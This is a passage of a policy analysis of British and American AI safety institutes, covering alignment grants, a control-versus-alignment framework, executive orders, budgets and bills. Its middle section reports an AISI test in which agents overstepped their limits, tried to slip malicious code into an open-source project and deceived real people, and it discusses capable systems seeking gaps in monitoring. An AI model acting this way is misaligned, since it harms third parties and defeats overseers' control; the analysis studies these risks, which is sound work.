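Kyle warned Onwurah about risks from the models themselves. He admitted that nobody knew the full extent of those risks, but said a country putting AI into its critical infrastructure could not safely ignore them.

This defines a security risk by the damage it does, whoever or whatever causes it. If an AI system shuts down part of the electricity grid, hospitals lose power whether a foreign spy gave the order or the system was pursuing a badly specified goal. Elsewhere in the letter, Kyle wrote that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from" to explain why AISI should test models from every country, but the same reasoning applies to harm that no person planned.

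Other officials used the argument too. In March 2025 AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, included human oversight of autonomous systems among the aims of the new Challenge Fund, as SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported. By July, Kyle was saying that alignment had been at the heart of AISI's work "since day one". That was an exaggeration, because although loss of control had been on AISI's list since 2023, AISI gave alignment its own heading only in May 2025.

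Ministers also made a commercial argument. In July 2025 the government said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, relied almost entirely on this argument. A year after Kyle removed the word "safety" from AISI's name, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that safety should be "baked into" AI from the outset.

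### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists the founding partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also joined. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

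The sum was large for the field but modest for a government. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had paid for about $12 million (£9 million) of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency already had a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

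On 20 February 2026, the government announced that the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money, and Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute were among the other new partners, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The government did not state in either announcement how much of the total was its own. The total therefore shows that AISI could persuade others to pay for alignment research, but not how much the British state was willing to spend on it.

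The selection process shows AISI's own effort more clearly. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, having allowed four weeks for this stage. It then funded 60 projects from eight countries, at most 7.5% of the applications.

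If AISI and its partners divided the £27 million among 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000. AISI offered awards of between £50,000 and £1 million, and CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project* describes awards of $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. For comparison, AISI's *Grants* gives a maximum of £200,000 for the Challenge Fund.

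AI companies' involvement in the fund raises a question about AISI's independence, since AISI tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict is smaller than if the companies were paying for tests of their own products. But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and AISI said the final decisions would draw on those reviews, so a company could have some influence over which ideas the fund supported.

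The government and AISI both promised a second round in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. In February AISI had described the £27 million as the total available, but it now wrote that the first round had awarded more than that. If this used up the money, it would explain why there was no second round. The government had also disbanded AISI's parent department in July, which may have delayed new grants.

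### What AISI asked applicants to solve

AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions, and every project had to address at least one of them. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. AISI calls this work "control". The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, and AISI calls this work "alignment".

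A simple formula shows how they fit together. If a system attempts something harmful in a share *a* of its runs, and protections stop a share *c* of those attempts, then

share of runs in which a harmful attempt succeeds = a × (1 − c).

Suppose a system makes such an attempt in 8% of runs and the protections stop 95% of attempts. About one run in 250 then ends with a successful attempt. Alignment researchers could halve that rate by making attempts half as frequent, and control researchers could do so by halving the share of attempts that get through.

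However, *c* may depend on the system, because a capable one might look for gaps in the monitoring and act only where it finds one. Researchers who staged clumsy attempts would then overestimate *c*. They need attempts as good as the system's own, so a control test is usually a contest between people (or models) who attack and people who defend.

The fund created demand for evaluation indirectly. AISI asked for "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce the risk, so a researcher who only wanted to measure how often models misbehave was not the obvious candidate for funding. But nobody can tell whether a mitigation works without measuring *a* or *c*.

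AISI arranged its research areas by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it deliberately favoured fields it thought people in AI safety underrated. The three awards AISI chose to describe reflect this.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues a hidden agenda. The design also tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. People can rely on the written reasoning only if it matches what the system is doing, which researchers would have to test. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory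 board. AISI wrote that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the advisers may have had no part in the decision.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to the control of AI systems. One of their subjects is memory. Unlike an employer with a worker, a developer can make an AI system forget yesterday's inspection, which may allow forms of control that would not work on people.

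At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether better prediction lets researchers steer training away from misaligned solutions. If the project succeeds, it would reduce *a*, though probably not soon.

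### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI measured *a* by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI set agents a cyber security challenge and ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

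On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour, then searched the records and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, directed at real people and organisations. The table shows the results by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
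| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. Agents also tried to deceive other real people, and one left material that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. According to Scientific American, AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

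Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so a repeat of the experiment could easily give a much higher or lower rate.

The results also do not rule out misbehavior in the other five models, which averaged about nine runs each. A model with a one-in-four chance of misbehaving in each run would have about an 8% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

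#### How much of it was the set-up

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Given the unrestricted access and the missing classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

AISI accepted part of this. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve without going beyond the task.

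These facts explain why the agents could reach real people, but only partly why they tried. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended, and switching off a filter removes an obstacle without giving the agent a reason to deceive anybody. Willison's point is stronger as a criticism of AISI's precautions than as a reason to dismiss the behaviour, since companies will also give agents difficult tasks, internet access and imperfect instructions.

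AISI could not say whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and the evidence from its early analysis was mixed. An agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may be careless, but one that knows the people are real and continues is a more serious alignment problem.

A study designed to measure behaviour could separate these explanations. Researchers could give only half the agents a clear rule about staying within the task, and make the challenge solvable for only some agents in each group. They could also replace the internet with a convincing copy, so that no stranger was at risk. AISI's experiment tested hacking ability, so it did not include these comparisons.

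The incident has nevertheless changed what AISI wants to measure. It is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff may have missed, and introducing systems to monitor tests as they run. It also planned an independent review with METR. AISI concluded that harm may come from agents with special access inside a laboratory, as well as from people misusing public models. By August 2026, a minister warning about the models themselves could cite an incident at the government's own institute, whereas Kyle had cited a scientific review in February 2025.

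### American interest under other names

Lutnick left alignment and loss of control out of CAISI's tasks, but the AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought back some of that concern with a DARPA-led programme on interpretability and control. Transformer described this as a call for funding similar to Britain's, which overstates the similarity because the White House named no sum.

CAISI studied misaligned behaviour without calling it that. Its study of cheating found models doing things their developers did not intend, though CAISI was mainly concerned that the cheating made benchmark scores unreliable. Its January 2026 call for comments on agent security also covered models that pursue the wrong objectives.

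An American researcher with a good test of misbehaviour could therefore interest CAISI in it by showing that it made scores more reliable or agents more secure. AISI also paid for work on why models misbehave and how to build models that do not. It offered grants of up to £1 million, while CAISI asked for written comments, which respondents supplied at their own expense.

After the agent incidents of summer 2026, the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September mentioned alignment by name. A promise by companies about their own systems is weaker evidence of government demand than a new team or budget at CAISI would be. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft about uplift, which concerns people misusing models. The draft continued the earlier programme, though one draft doesn't rule out other plans in Washington.

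### Whether the security label helped

The word "security" may have protected alignment research in Britain, because a minister who had just promised to keep AISI out of arguments about bias and free speech could defend work on uncontrollable AI as a matter of national safety. AISI added an alignment heading three months after the renaming, and the Alignment Project followed less than three months later.

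The timing fits this reading but does not prove it. AISI had worked on loss of control since 2023, and models were becoming more capable, so it might have expanded the research under its old name. Philanthropies and AI companies also had their own reasons to contribute. The American case suggests the security label alone was not enough. Lutnick's mandate also centred on national security, yet he dropped the autonomy testing that Biden had ordered. In Britain, Kyle specifically said that a model could be a security risk without a malicious user.

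Alignment research may have survived only where people could present misalignment as a security threat. AISI's two questions support this reading, because both concern actions that endanger collective security. Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to give equally careful advice to everyone, but the chatbot learns to give less careful advice to people who write poor English. That is an alignment failure under the ordinary definition, since the system does not do what its developer intended. It would be hard to fit under either question, and Kyle had said that AISI would not focus on bias.

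But AISI applied the idea of a threat loosely, and that idea fits the fund's wording better than the research AISI supported. Part of Bergemann and Morris's project is about how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, which has no obvious connection to national security. AISI also published social research on sycophancy, and ministers promoted alignment as a way to increase public trust.

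The October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is more than the Alignment Project had raised from governments, companies and charities combined. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the wider package by the need to withstand cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats".

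The new unit may help alignment researchers, because investigating an incident can reveal a great deal about why an agent misbehaved. It will not replace grants for theoretical work that might take years to produce a safer training method. The Treasury said that AISI's extra £120 million was for developing standards to guard against the risks of AI, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. AISI could spend some of the money on a second round of alignment grants, but the Treasury's description does not commit it to do so.

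## The June 2026 order and the dispute over who tests and who publishes

While Britain was giving AISI more money, officials in Washington were arguing over whether CAISI or the security agencies should lead the testing of American models, and over who should see the results.

CAISI lacked stable leadership in 2026. In April, the White House asked Collin Burns to resign four days after he became the centre's head. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, relaying a Washington Post report, says officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director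 of NIST, took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

Most people who know how to build and test frontier models learned to do so at a handful of companies, so a rule against hiring from them would leave CAISI with few candidates. The White House does not seem to have applied such a rule, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, remained CAISI's head of AI safety. The objection to Burns was apparently about Anthropic specifically.

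In May, CAISI's announcement of its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the web. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Removing the announcement did not itself cancel the agreements, and the government's page was not the only public record of them, since Microsoft had its own account of the partnership, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

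### What the order gave to the security agencies

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would make the final decision.

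NIST had a much smaller part. The three bodies had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, about the process as a whole. But the order does not name either of them among the officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, and it does not mention CAISI.

Trump also asked for a voluntary framework through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development would count as a covered frontier model;
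- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners.

He explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. Thirty days is long enough for automated tests but too short for most uplift studies.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, describes the process as one "against which industry may assess their models". That suggests companies could run the tests themselves and see where their models succeeded. Under the order, however, the agencies assess the models and share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order is the better guide because the agencies have to carry it out.

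Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. In practice they had a good case, since CAISI's May agreements allowed classified testing and its TRAINS taskforce already included the NSA. Formally, though, Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations. The new process covered only cyber testing, so responsibility for chemical and biological testing did not change.

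Other parts of the order created demand for defensive research. The White House budget office had 30 days to look for grant programmes that had money for using AI to detect software vulnerabilities. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to find, confirm and help fix such vulnerabilities. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate vulnerability reports across agencies. NDTV pointed out that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

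The framework was voluntary, but the government could delay a release in other ways. In June it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for nearly three weeks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision, and CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on it.

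### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm or deny the instruction and said only that the administration was working closely together.

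Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power, partly out of self-interest, because it already worked with CAISI and security officials might be more willing to delay a launch. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing would slow deployment no matter who ran it.

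On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI, which would publish "to the extent possible". He also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. In fact, the order has the director decide which models are covered but does not say who decides what to share.

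CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks later, on 17 July. It had finished the assessment on 8 July, so any delay was short. The announcement does not mention the halt or say whether it had ended. These are the centre's main publications after the reported instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Published with |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | No partner |
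| 23 July | Cyber assessment of Kimi K3 (Chinese) | AISI |
| 17 September | Cyber assessment of GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | No partner named |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents | NSA and CISA |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | No partner named |

All three model assessments are of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report names the American models it uses for comparison, while the Kimi K3 report refers to American models only as an unnamed group. NIST's list of AI news from mid-November includes no report devoted to an American model, though the list is incomplete and omits the GLM-5.2 report.

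The halt may not have caused this, since the assessments CAISI published before June were also about Chinese models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but had published only a few. So the public mainly lost a potential source of information about American models.

ABC News wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The claim is too broad for the whole period since June, though it may fairly describe the weeks after 17 September, when the centre published guidance but apparently no new model assessment.

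British government publications gave American readers some of the missing information. AISI's August report on its misbehaving agents identified two American models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by name.

AISI can do this only while it has access. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had finished reviewing them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model and admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume its access was permanent.

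### What classification does to research

Agencies are likely to give classified testing to national laboratories and contractors that already have cleared staff, instead of openly inviting proposals. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship and a background check that can take months, and many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign citizens. Academics also need to publish to advance their careers, and classification can prevent them from publishing.

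Results also become much harder to check. CAISI published DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on each benchmark, so readers could question the 8-month figure. If the NSA announced only that a model was above the threshold, nobody outside the agency could question that finding in the same way.

A developer or an outside statistician would need to know the number of tasks in the test to tell how much the result depended on luck. If the government set the designation threshold at 60% on a test of 100 equally difficult tasks, a model with a true success rate of 62% would score below it by chance about 30% of the time and escape designation. With 400 tasks, this would happen about 19% of the time.

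How much developers learn depends on what the agencies share. If a developer hears only that its model is covered, it will not know whether the model wrote a new exploit or followed a known one, and these call for different safeguards. The joint work of CAISI and AISI on agent hijacking was more useful because OpenAI and Anthropic could use the findings to improve security. Large companies can employ people with clearances to receive classified results, but a start-up or a university may have nobody with a clearance.

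Outside evaluators cannot tell which problems the government has already solved, so they may spend a year repeating its work or overlook a gap that officials know about.

There are good reasons, however, to keep cyber tests secret. Publishing a test built around an unrepaired flaw in real software would reveal the flaw. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data. The NSA can also draw on knowledge of military networks and foreign hackers that universities lack.

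The agencies could preserve much of this protection by keeping the tasks secret, even if they published the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the margin of error. The order neither requires nor forbids this approach.

### Money and staff

In July 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI had about $15 million for the year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology.

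The table compares this with the British government's planned budgets for AISI, at $1.33 to the pound.

| AISI's planned budget | In dollars | Compared with CAISI's $15m | Compared with $10m, without the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66m in 2025–26 | $88m | 5.9 times | 8.8 times |
| £60m in 2026–27 | $80m | 5.3 times | 8.0 times |

Transformer's ratio is therefore right if it used the £66 million that AISI still listed on its website in June. For the budget year already under way, "just over five times" would be more accurate. The extra £120 million announced in October will widen the gap.

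AISI also funds alignment grants and large social studies, which CAISI does not, so the gap in spending on model testing alone is probably smaller than the gap in total budgets. CAISI can also draw on the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies with their own budgets. But American AI engineers usually earn more than British ones, so CAISI gets less of their time for the same money.

The staffing comparison is harder to check because it came without headcounts. AISI had over 100 technical staff by March 2026. If both figures count the same kind of employee, CAISI would have had no more than a few dozen.

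Transformer also looked at system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but listed none from CAISI. This is a useful sign of how much AISI contributed, though two cards are a small sample. The lack of credits for CAISI doesn't show that it found nothing, because a developer can mention only what its testers allow, and CAISI may have reported faults privately or in a classified setting.

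### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would give the centre the basis in law that it still lacked.

| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act |
| Main purpose | Measure security risks and support American leadership | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI |
| Model testing | Classified or unclassified, through voluntary agreements | Uses public information or information that others volunteer |
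| Weapons risks | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same, plus threats to energy security |
| Synthetic content | Not mentioned | Detection, labelling and watermarking |
| Latest recorded step | Committee markup, late June 2026 | Referred to committee, 26 February 2026 |

H.R. 9363 addresses the June dispute more directly. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would include the centre's director in any interagency meeting on AI policy called by the president's office, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The centre would compare American and adversary systems, look for vulnerabilities and support standards on subjects including interpretability. It could hire up to 15 experts on special pay.

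The centre would also have 180 days to publish its own definition of the AI systems its work covered, in coordination with the intelligence director and CISA. If the NSA's threshold under the June order were still in force, a developer could face two official lists that did not match.

The bill offers weaker protection for publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to, so anyone who wanted one kept secret would only need to persuade the director. Without a developer's consent, the centre could not publish information the developer had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. These conditions might persuade more companies to cooperate, but they would also make it easier to publish a report on a Chinese open-weight model, which can be tested without its developer's help, than one on an unreleased American model.

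The bill would authorise $20 million a year, because House rules barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. That is a third more than CAISI had in 2026, but only a quarter of AISI's planned budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could do something similar to its present work, "but maybe a little bit better". A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million. Most Democrats disliked its limits on state AI laws, and by July it had almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

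S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and would give the centre 17 functions, which are closer to NIST's mix of work before 2025. The centre would evaluate tools for detecting fakes, so research on synthetic content would again have an American sponsor. It would also coordinate with foreign institutes on shared testing methods and keep a list of occupations for which people need AI training. The 17 functions do not include work on bias or discrimination.

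By the autumn, neither the House bill nor the Senate bill appeared to have taken effect. The centre was still working from Lutnick's six tasks, and its new name did not match the name in either bill.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The new name came from Trump's order of 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes his reason, that the term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for now and gave officials 60 days to suggest a new one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

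NIST last modified its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. By 16 October CAISI was publishing under the name CAISSI.

CAISSI's six tasks are almost word for word the ones Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other change is in the task on standards. In the 2025 wording, which SSTI and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduce, CAISI worked with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while CAISSI's version mentions only NIST staff. This may reflect an internal reorganisation, but it does not change what researchers are asked to measure.

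On 16 October, CAISSI issued guidance with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, setting out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent breaks the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. An agent that an attacker has hijacked does not count, because the attacker gave it instructions.

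The definition separates misbehaviour from hijacking, which most of CAISI's agent tests had measured. It also restores some of the autonomy work that Lutnick had left out in 2025. The agencies asked companies to define what each agent may do, attack their own monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and place decoys that reveal when an agent exceeds its permissions, all of which evaluators can test. Members of a task group in NIST's consortium commented on the document, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so some outside researchers contributed to it.

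Companies are to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to both CAISSI and the NSA's centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Budd had asked for this kind of cooperation. The last of the ten practices asks companies to tell the public about incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate, but the government has made no similar commitment about its own test results.

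On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* named its head as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other three leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of the four runs NIST or the Commerce Department.

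The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations on cyber security, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. Most of these subjects overlap with CAISSI's work. The White House could extend the Force or pass its work to another body, so it was still undecided at the end of November who would lead American testing.

### Audits as another source of demand

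The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September might create demand for evaluation that does not depend on any of these agencies. The companies promised to test their models internally, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. According to Hindustan Times, the "independent auditors" would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to stop their tools from accessing other people's computer systems in unintended ways.

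Unlike government testing, a private audit needs no money from Congress, and the auditor can hire people who don't have security clearances. For a small testing company, even one regular client among the six could be worth more than a government call for comments.

But an auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. The accord is voluntary, and signatories could still limit what the auditor sees or keep the report private. The Great American AI Act draft would have required frontier companies to have an auditor licensed under a scheme run by CAISI, but companies could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

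The accord's standard is also narrow, because it depends on what the designer intended. If a company designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, and the chatbot does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. In AISI's studies of emotional attachment, the same behaviour would count as a possible harm.

CAISSI may still influence these audits. Its October practices recommend that outside auditors check how companies control and monitor their agents, and its mandate allows agreements with private evaluators. If auditors use those practices as a checklist, CAISSI could shape what they measure without paying for the tests or receiving the results.
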